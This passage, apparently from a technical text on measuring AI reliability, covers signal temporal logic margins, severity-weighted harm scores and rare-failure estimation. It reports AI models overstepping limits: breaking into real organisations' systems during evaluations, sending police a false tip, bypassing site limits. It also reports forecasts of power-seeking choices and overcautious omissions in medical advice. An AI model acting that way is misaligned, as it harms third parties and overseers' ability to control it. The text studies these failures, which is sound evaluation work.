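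A stability radius is a stronger result than an STL margin because it covers every behaviour of every model within the distance, but somebody has to supply the model and choose the distance. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that current AI agents work out what to do with tools and in environments that nobody completely modelled in advance. Model measuring is therefore more practical for the conventional software around an agent than for the agent. Even without a model of the agent, an engineer could calculate how many messages an approval system can lose before it lets an unapproved action through.

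### Searching for violations

Margins are most useful in practice for finding failures. In a method engineers call falsification, a tester can try an input, change it in whatever direction lowers the margin, and repeat until the margin falls below zero. A tester who sees only whether each input passed or failed can't learn from a pass where to look next.

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used a language model to run the search. One of their test systems is a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The input is seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reached 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reached 120.2, a margin of −0.21. The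 first run came close to failing in time as well as in speed, because the car passed 120 shortly after the 20 seconds ended.

In each round, their program LLM-Falsifier gives the language model the rule, the names of the inputs, and the margins of earlier attempts, along with the moment when each margin was smallest. The model proposes a new input, a simulator runs it, and the program computes the margin. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this on 21 rules from a 2025 competition, with ten searches for each rule. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of them. These are some of the results, including the average number of simulations in successful searches:

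| System under test | LLM-Falsifier | Best competition tool | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit | 10 of 10 searches (1.0) | 10 of 10 (4.8) | none |
| F-16 system for avoiding the ground | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) | none |
| Neural-network controller, first rule | 1 of 10 (97.0) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 10 of 10 (38.6) |
| Neural-network controller, second rule | none | 10 of 10 (30.9) | none |
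| Steam condenser with a neural-network controller | none | 10 of 10 (45.1) | none |
| Car, one rule about gear changes | none | 10 of 10 (8.7) | 1 of 10 (923.0) |

LLM-Falsifier had at most 100 simulations per search, while the other methods had 1,500, so its results might improve with more simulations. FReaK was the best competition tool in all six rows. It builds a simplified model of the system and searches it for the behaviour with the lowest margin.

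On six of the 21 rules, LLM-Falsifier found a violation in its first simulation every time. It had no margins yet, so these successes came from what the language model had learned about words such as "throttle" and "speed". FReaK's results are better evidence that margins help. On the second neural-network rule, FReaK found a violation after about 31 simulations on average, while random search found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each.

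The table also shows why a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that a system is safe. LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of four of the rules, although FReaK found violations of all four in every search. A developer who had used only LLM-Falsifier might have concluded that the steam condenser was safe. The lowest margin in a search shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Like other adversarial tests, a successful search doesn't measure how often a failure will happen in use, since few drivers hold the throttle fully open for 20 seconds from a standstill.

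Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to traffic. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts the STL rules for a dangerous scenario. A solver then works out how an attacking vehicle moves, and after that how the car under attack responds. The exact margin determines whether the scenario meets the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, uses STL margins with several objectives at once, which raises the question of how to compare margins in different units.

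### Mixed units

Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 2 m and a speed of at most 30 m/s. Its smallest gap is 2.3 m and its top speed is 29.8 m/s, so the margins are 0.3 and 0.2. The combined margin is the smaller of the two, 0.2, which comes from the speed. If the tester records speed in km/h instead, the speed margin becomes 0.72, and the combined margin becomes 0.3, which comes from the gap. The car obeys the rule in both cases, but the choice of units changes the combined margin and which part of the rule looks closest to failure.

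Mixed units can also mislead a search. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, discuss the rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine runs at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the margin is the larger of

4,000 − engine speed and car speed − 20.

To break the rule, a search has to get the engine above 4,000 revolutions per minute while the car stays slow. At 3,000, the margin is 1,000 whether the car's speed is 100 or 21, so slowing the car down does not reduce the margin the search is using.

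Zhang and colleagues' search works on one part of the rule at a time, usually the part whose margin has fallen furthest relative to its starting value, a ratio that has no units. When they multiplied some of the measured quantities by factors between 0.01 and 1,000, the method worked almost equally well. This solves the problem for searching, but a tester who wants to report one margin for a whole rule still has to decide how many metres of gap are equivalent to one metre per second of speed.

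### Averages and smooth approximations

The standard margin of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. A car that comes within 2.3 m once and a car that stays at 2.3 m for an hour both get a margin of 0.3 m. Several researchers have therefore replaced the minimum with an average, but a simple average can hide violations. If a car's four gaps are 6.0, 4.1, 1.7 and 3.0 m, its margins are 4.0, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.0 m. The average is 1.7 m, higher than the 0.3 m of the two cars that obeyed the rule, even though this car broke it. Akazaki and Hasuo warn that positive and negative margins can cancel in this way, and they keep separate scores for the two.

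In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) keep a single score, but if there is any violation, they count every good moment as zero before averaging so that good moments can't cancel bad ones. Ignoring a rescaling they apply first, the example above would score −0.3/4 = −0.075. The sign is now right, but the size still depends on the length of the record. The same violation in a record of 400 readings would score −0.00075, although the car came just as close to the vehicle ahead.

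Smooth approximations cause a similar problem. Developers who want to train or control a system with margins often prefer a formula without the abrupt switches of a minimum or maximum. A common replacement for the maximum of n values is

(1/β) × log(e^(βv₁) + … + e^(βvₙ)),

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. *ScanSTL* (2026), which describes a program for computing margins, gives the largest possible error as log(n)/β. With 1,000 readings and β = 10, that is 0.69. Suppose a robot must come within 1 m of its charger at some point, and it stays 1.1 m away for all 1,000 readings. Its true margin is −0.1 m, but the smooth version gives about +0.59 m. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that a positive smooth score proves nothing until it exceeds the possible error. A developer can train with the smooth version and still use the exact one for the final check.

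### Rules with nothing to measure

STL needs numbers that change over time, and cars and robots produce many of them. Many important rules for language models involve no such number. "Never tell a stranger a patient's diagnosis" and "ask before deleting files" are either kept or broken. A tester can write these rules in STL, but the margin will always be 1 or −1, which gives no more information than a yes or no. A tester could try to measure how close a message comes to revealing a diagnosis, for example with embeddings, but would face the problems with negations and numbers described earlier.

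Most work on language-model agents therefore uses logics without margins. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists six systems that translate rules into linear temporal logic, which gives only a yes or no, and describes STL as a natural choice for robots and other physical systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a program that treats a conversation as a record of events and checks it against rules about what must have happened earlier.

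Yes-or-no rules can work well when software enforces them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks rules about the order of an agent's actions while the model is writing and prevents output that would break them. The paper reports that agents under Agent-C's control followed the rules in 100% of cases and did no harm on several benchmarks. An agent that can't break a rule doesn't need a margin for it. But Agent-C can enforce only the rules that someone thought to write down, and a badly worded one could fail in the same way as the rule for the chemical reactor.

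Two other projects measure something in the model itself. *Confidence over Time* (2026) applies STL to a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. If the rule requires confidence to stay at or above 0.6 and the lowest value is 0.65, the margin is 0.05. The margin measures how steady the model's confidence was, but a model can be confident and wrong. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for driving and household agents. The monitor estimates the probability that an agent will keep a rule, so that it can step in before a violation.

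Some rules for software agents do involve quantities, such as limits on spending or on the number of actions without approval. Their margins are less useful as warnings than those of physical systems. The gap in front of a car shrinks gradually, which usually gives the driver or the software some time to react. An agent that has spent $60 of its $100 limit has a margin of $40, but its next purchase may cost $500.

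## Weighting errors by the harm they do

A margin of $40 shows how close an agent is to its spending limit, but not how much harm it would do by going over. Pass rates, shares of correct parts and edit distances leave out harm as well. To include it, testers grade each error by severity, give each grade a number called a weight, and add up the weights instead of the errors:

average harm = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / n.

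Here n is the number of test cases, n₁ is the number of errors of the mildest grade, and w₁ is the weight of that grade.

### From hazards to weights

The grades should come from a study of what can go wrong. Testers should settle them before seeing any results, so that a developer can't decide afterwards that its own system's errors were mild. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis for such studies, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts it to AI. An analyst lists the ways a system can fail and, for each one, records the causes, the effects, how people could detect the failure, and what could prevent it or limit the damage. The list should include unacceptable behaviour that leads to a correct result, such as an agent finishing its task by using data it had no permission to read.

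An error's grade depends on its effect, not its size. A tenfold overdose of a vitamin may do nothing, while a tenfold overdose of insulin can kill. In the medication example, the analyst would grade Assistant A's ten tenfold overdoses as severe and might cautiously grade Assistant B's fifty doses, which were one percent too high, as mild.

If a mild error has a weight of 1 and a severe one has a weight of 100, Assistant A's errors add up to 1,000 and Assistant B's to 50. A had the higher pass rate, 99% to B's 95%, but by this measure it does 20 times as much harm. If a severe error instead has weight w, A's total is 10w and B's is still 50. A therefore ranks below B if the hospital considers a tenfold overdose more than five times as bad as a dose that is off by one percent.

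### The Princeton study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a severity-weighted score among twelve measures of how dependable AI agents are. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other benchmark was τ-bench, in which the agent handles refund and booking requests from an airline's simulated customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

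Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. If it succeeded in a share p of the five runs, its consistency on that task was

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so a useless agent can be perfectly consistent. The score is 0.36 if the agent succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The real agents were not very consistent, and many failed on some runs of tasks they could solve, which is the gap between pass@k and pass^k described earlier. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

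The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but several did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. After each task, the agents rated their confidence. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were not much better than older models at recognising which of their answers were wrong. From the oldest models to the newest, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

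To measure safety on τ-bench, another AI model checked the record of each run for violations of four rules. The agent must not make changes the customer didn't authorise, must charge and refund the right amounts, must check the customer's identity, and must not let customers persuade it to break the airline's policies. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

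Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs. Even if an agent committed no severe violations in any of them, its true rate of severe violations could be as high as 2.3%, or higher if runs of the same task tend to go wrong together.

### A safety score that averages harm

Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of violations in one formula:

safety score = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation).

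P is the share of tasks with a violation, and E is the average weight of those violations. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium-severity one 0.5, and a high-severity one 1. If an agent commits several violations in a task, only the worst one counts.

Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks, and another commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Their scores are

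1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 and 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99.

An airline would probably consider an AI agent that sometimes forgets to mention a baggage fee safer than one that sometimes cancels another customer's booking.

The weights also depend on where the team drew the lines between grades. The AI judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example. But the team counts this range as medium when it converts the ratings into weights. An agent that exposed personal data in 2% of its tasks would therefore score 0.99, instead of the 0.98 it would score if those errors counted as high.

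Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They explain that dangerous violations are rare, so an average would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. If such an agent scored 0.80 on each of the three existing components, adding safety as a fourth would raise its score from 0.80 to about 0.85. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

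The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because multiplying probability by severity is a way of averaging. Rabanser and colleagues take the formula from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick warned that the product equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. They preferred to show risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. A safety claim is very close to a point on that curve.

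### Limits for each grade, worst cases and the mean of the worst fraction

The simplest alternative to an average is to set a separate limit for each grade of severity, as engineers usually do. Aviation regulators, for example, classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and set stricter limits for each successive class. An airline could similarly accept an agent only if it commits low-severity violations in fewer than 5% of tasks and high-severity ones in fewer than 0.1%. The agent with 4% low-severity violations would pass, and the one with 1% high-severity violations would fail. This method needs no weights, and good results in one grade can't make up for bad ones in another. It does need more testing, since the airline would have to see about 3,000 tasks without a high-severity violation before accepting an agent.

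A tester could also report only the worst result. That separates the two agents clearly, but the result depends on how many tasks the tester runs. A test of 20 tasks would miss the second agent's severe violations 82% of the time, and a test of 130 tasks would miss them 27% of the time. Running more tasks can't improve the worst result and may make it worse, so the measure penalises developers who test thoroughly.

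Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is a compromise between the worst case and the mean. It is the average harm in the worst fraction of cases, and the tester chooses the fraction. If the fraction is 100%, it equals the ordinary mean, and as the fraction shrinks, it approaches the worst case. These are the results for the two agents:

| | Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks | High-severity violations in 1% of tasks |
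|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Worst case | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the worst 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the worst 4% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the second agent, half of the worst 2% of tasks are high-severity violations and the other half have no violations, so the mean is 0.50. From 4% upwards, the measure no longer distinguishes the agents, because the fraction includes all the violations of both. The tester therefore has to choose a fraction about as small as the rate of the failures that matter. For failures that happen once in a million uses, that would take millions of test cases. Even the worst 1% of a 1,000-case test is only ten results.

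### Graded errors in translation

Researchers in machine translation have used severity weights for years. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error in a text and grade its severity. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used this method in a 2021 study, *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They gave a minor error a weight of 1 and a major error, one that could mislead the reader, a weight of 5. Minor punctuation errors had a weight of 0.1, and a passage too garbled to be called a translation had a weight of 25. By this measure, human translators did clearly better than the best machine systems of the time, although untrained raters had preferred some of the machine translations.

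Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best combined a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. That was reasonable for measuring translation quality, but the weight didn't come from a study of harm. A wrong number counts 5 whether it is the price of a hotel room or the dose on a medicine label, and a hospital would need to grade those errors differently.

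### Harm from medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades medical errors by the harm they could do to the patient. Its benchmark is based on questions that general practitioners sent to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases from ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants that change details irrelevant to the right advice, which makes 1,100 tasks in all. The team listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one.

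The ratings run from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 to 9 are appropriate, so leaving them out is an error of omission. Actions rated 1 to 3 are inappropriate, so recommending them is an error of commission. Errors on actions rated 3 or 7 carry mild potential harm, those rated 2 or 8 moderate harm, and those rated 1 or 9 severe harm. In one case, a cancer patient had reacted dangerously to an infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and monitoring.

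Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical AI tools that search the literature before they answer. The best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst system's in 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, an imaginary adviser who never recommends anything could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

As the imaginary adviser shows, a score that counts only forbidden actions does not penalise a system for failing to help. An airline agent that refused every request would break none of the four τ-bench rules and would get a perfect safety score. The Princeton team would still see that it was useless, because they report accuracy separately. In medicine, refusing can itself cause harm, so a tester who counts only harmful actions will make an overcautious system look safe.

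The share of omissions depends partly on how much a tester expects an answer to contain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and that many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor who asked about one drug might not expect the reply to cover. The rates also describe the harm that could result in selected cases if a doctor followed the advice exactly, so they don't measure how often patients come to harm. The grading of severity was cautious, though, because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise received a lower grade.

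Even a small benchmark can show that omissions are concentrated in certain situations. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from omitted medical advice on a scale of 0 to 4 in 60 scenarios. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous for someone who won't stop), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five responses and Anthropic's Opus averaged 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios from another group, "Golden Hour". A clinic that treats drug users couldn't see this pattern from an average over all the scenarios.

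The result also depends on which harms count. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to consider only medical harm to the patient and ignore costs. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing physicians with a jury of language models that scores seven kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm. An unnecessary but painless scan that costs a patient $2,000 could be nearly harmless under Wu and colleagues' instructions but quite harmful under the jury's criteria.

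### Severe failures in Anthropic's tests

The counts in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) show how hard it is to put a rate on rare severe failures. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In three incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations. These involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even if each of the six had the full weight of 1, the safety score over all the runs would be 0.99996.

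In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in records its first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but those records included logs of parts of larger runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

Neither rate predicts what a model would do if the same mistake happened again. Anthropic tested this by simulating the situation in the most worrying incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation, particularly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in one. The safety score of 0.99996 mostly reflects how rarely the models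 got the opportunity, and it could fall sharply if they had internet access more often.

Pan and colleagues make a similar point about incident reports in general. A list of failures can help engineers classify causes, but they can't calculate a failure rate from it unless someone also records the exposure, such as the number of hours worked or tools used. Here, the relevant exposure would be the number of runs in which a model could reach real systems and had a reason to attack them.

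People can also disagree about how severe an incident was. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites and judged their real-world impact minimal. In one of them, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A filter marked it as spam and it never reached an investigator, so it did almost no harm. The police nevertheless called the matter serious and said the two-month delay in telling them was unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

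Anthropic graded what happened, while the police were probably also thinking of what a false witness statement could do to a murder investigation. A hazard analysis normally grades the possible effect. The hospital in the medication example would likewise grade a tenfold overdose as severe even if a nurse caught it in time.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Nobody knows how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error. Different projects have chosen widely different ratios, and the choice can change which system looks safer. Here are the two medication assistants under five sets of weights. The last set is inferred from aviation, where each class of failure from major to catastrophic has to be about 100 times rarer than the class below it. If the aim were for each class to contribute equally to the total harm, each step up in severity would multiply the weight by 100, so on a three-grade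 scale a severe error would weigh 10,000 times as much as a mild one.

| Source of the weights | Mild error | Severe error | Total for Assistant A | Total for Assistant B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | A |
| Princeton agent study | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 12.5 | A |
| Translation study | 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 | neither |
| NOHARM | 1 | 24 | 240 | 50 | B |
| Aviation limits | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 | B |

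The assistant that writes potentially fatal orders scores better under the Princeton weights. None of these schemes was designed for medication orders, and the Princeton judge might not have counted a one percent error at all. But a tester who borrowed the weights without considering the drug could easily recommend the wrong assistant.

The NOHARM team chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm because small changes to these weights hardly altered the ranking of the models. That stability doesn't show that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm, or that the ranking is correct.

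A pass rate gives every error the same weight, which is harder to defend than most alternatives, so leaving out weights doesn't avoid the problem. A tester can instead report the ratio of harms at which the ranking changes. For the medication assistants, that ratio is five to one. A hospital can be sure that a fatal overdose is more than five times as bad as a one percent error without knowing exactly how bad the overdose is.

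### Grades give only an order

Another objection is that severity grades are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose one system makes ten moderate errors and another makes three severe ones. If moderate errors have a weight of 8 and severe errors 24, the totals are 80 and 72, so the second system looks safer. If the moderate weight is 2, which still ranks moderate below severe, the totals are 20 and 72, and the first looks safer.

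In traditional failure mode and effects analysis, engineers rated each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the three ratings. A fatal failure rated 10, 2 and 3 got the same priority, 60, as an annoyance rated 3, 5 and 4. In 2019 a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a table that considers severity first.

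Some comparisons hold whatever the weights are. Let a be the number of errors that are mild or worse, b the number that are moderate or worse, and c the number that are severe. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three grades, the total is

w₁a + (w₂ − w₁)b + (w₃ − w₂)c.

A severe error appears in all three counts, so it contributes w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) + (w₃ − w₂) = w₃, the weight for a severe error. Since the weights rise with severity, none of the three multipliers is negative. So if one system has no more errors than another on each of the three counts, its total can't be higher under any such weights.

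Assistant A makes 10 errors of each of three kinds, while Assistant B makes 50 of the first kind, a one percent overdose, and none of the other two. B makes more errors overall but fewer of the second and third kinds, so which assistant is safer depends on how the errors are weighted. If a pharmacologist finds that a one percent overdose of this drug has no effect, B's counts fall to zero and B is at least as safe as A on this test under any weights. Studying the hazards can therefore settle this comparison without agreement on the weights.

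### Frequent mild harm

Concentrating on severe failures can also hide how common an error is. Suppose an airline agent overcharges customers by one dollar. The mean of the worst 1% of cases is 0.25 on the Princeton scale whether it does this to one customer in a hundred or to every customer. With ten million customers, the airline would take $100,000 too much in the first case and $10 million in the second. The safety score based on the ordinary average does reflect this difference, falling from 0.9975 to 0.75.

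Mild harm can add up for one person as well. An analyst who looks at single orders may grade a slightly high dose as harmless, but a patient with weak kidneys who takes it every day for a year may accumulate a dangerous amount of the drug. In such cases, the analysis has to consider the whole course of treatment.

A rule that always puts severe harm first, however unlikely, would also rule out most medicines, since many carry a tiny risk of death. With a separate limit for each grade of harm, a hospital can be very strict about fatal errors and still refuse a system that makes a large share of patients slightly ill. The hospital has to decide how much mild harm it will accept, and patients may reasonably want a say.

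## Estimating rare failures from near failures

A failure that never appears in the test adds nothing to the total, even if it is a fatal error with a severity weight of 10,000. A tester can still learn something about it from near failures, as long as the test records a graded score for each case and not just a pass or a fail.

### When every test passes

Suppose a hospital tests two programs that must raise an alarm within 60 seconds when a patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous. Each program passes all of its 1,000 tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% for both. The first program never took longer than 12 seconds. The second was slower:

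| Time to raise the alarm | Tests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| More than 20 seconds | 100 |
| More than 30 seconds | 10 |
| More than 40 seconds | 1 |

Each extra ten seconds makes a delay ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the second program will take more than 50 seconds about once in 10,000 alarms and more than 60 seconds about once in 100,000. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 by counting failures, the hospital would need about 300,000 tests.

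The estimate depends on the pattern continuing past 40 seconds, where the hospital has no data. If a backup alarm takes over after 45 seconds, the true failure rate could be zero. If the program sometimes crashes and never raises the alarm, the rate could be far higher than one in 100,000, and the hospital could not detect this from the times of the successful alarms.

Engineers use the same reasoning to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, and traffic researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses. The reasoning is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

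### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

An answer from a language model is often either harmful or harmless, with no obvious grade in between. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore graded queries instead of answers, using the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query produces the behaviour being studied. Because a model's output is partly random, a query that got a harmless answer may still have had a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

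The team, mostly at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence. But many other sentences could convey the same information, so the result is only a proxy for the chance of a harmful answer.

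The forecast then takes four steps. The first is to turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where the logarithms are natural. The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million and 0.37 when p is one half.

Next, let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory allows three shapes for the top end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one in which, for high enough scores,

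log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Finally, they extend the line. Among n queries, the worst should lie near the point where S is 1/n, so its score is

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and its elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose that the highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is −2.5 and the tenth highest is −2.9, and that the line passes through both. Queries that are ten times rarer then score 0.4 higher, which gives this forecast:

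| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.5 | 1 in 195,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.1 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 100,000 | −1.7 | 1 in 240 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.3 | 1 in 39 |

If the tester had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, all of them would almost certainly have been harmless.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries. For misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Across all test sizes, which went down to 100 queries, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

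The team compared the straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The gap in accuracy was wider for forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold. The team made these forecasts only where queries crossed the threshold so rarely that a simple count would have been of little use. The straight-line forecast was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the baseline by at least 2,000. This is good evidence that the highest scores contain information missing from a count of failures.

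Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a failure and is answered once, the chance of at least one failure is 86%, although no single query looks dangerous.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team estimated elicitation probabilities by collecting at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases. In another experiment, they forecast how often different sets of developer instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the worst probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model may behave differently in real work than on such questions.

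With only ten scores, a different sample of test queries can produce quite a different line. The team also never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A service that handles billions of queries would need to extrapolate much further, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

### Subset simulation

Instead of extending a line into a region without data, a tester can collect data there by approaching the failure in stages. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published a way to do this, subset simulation, in 2001, and engineers have since used it to estimate how often structures fail. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a language model writes an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. The procedure is as follows:

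1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a chosen source, run the model on each, and record the length of the answer.
2. Find the length that only the longest 10% of the answers reach, for example 900 tokens.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts that reached it. Reject any change that brings the answer below 900 tokens. Accept the others at rates that keep each prompt as common, relative to the rest, as it is in the original source. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
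4. Find the length that the longest 10% of these answers reach, and repeat the third step with the new length.
5. Stop when at least 10% of the current answers reach 20,000 tokens, and record the exact share.

The events are nested, because every answer of 20,000 tokens has also passed all the shorter lengths. If F is the failure and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the intermediate events, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F | F₃),

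where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among cases where F₁ happens. If 30% of the answers in the last set reach 20,000 tokens, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

In this example, subset simulation takes 1,000 runs for the first set of prompts and 900 new runs for each of the other three, or 3,700 in all. Direct sampling would produce about one failure in the same number of runs. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives the relative error of direct sampling as roughly 1/√(Np) for N runs and a failure rate of p. If the prompts in each set were independent, subset simulation would have a relative error of about 17% here, and direct sampling would need more than 110,000 runs to match it. The actual reduction in runs is smaller because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

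A closely related method, multilevel splitting, discards the cases below each level, copies the rest and varies the copies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished answers. As the model writes, their program uses its internal state to estimate which answers are most likely to end in the failure, and shifts more of the sampling budget to them.

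### RARETRAP and excessive output

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to measure two faults in language models: answers that run on far too long and answers that repeat themselves. Their program, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

Subset simulation requires small random changes, which are hard to define for words. RARETRAP therefore represents each prompt by 200 random numbers, and uses the vocabulary of a separate language model, usually a small one, to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. The program makes its small changes to the numbers. These are some of the estimates for answers of at least 20,000 tokens, all with prompts from the same small model:

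| Model tested | Estimated failure rate | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

Phi-4-reasoning failed on all of the first 200 prompts, so RARETRAP stopped there. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, RARETRAP needed three intermediate lengths: 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, almost exactly as in the worked example.

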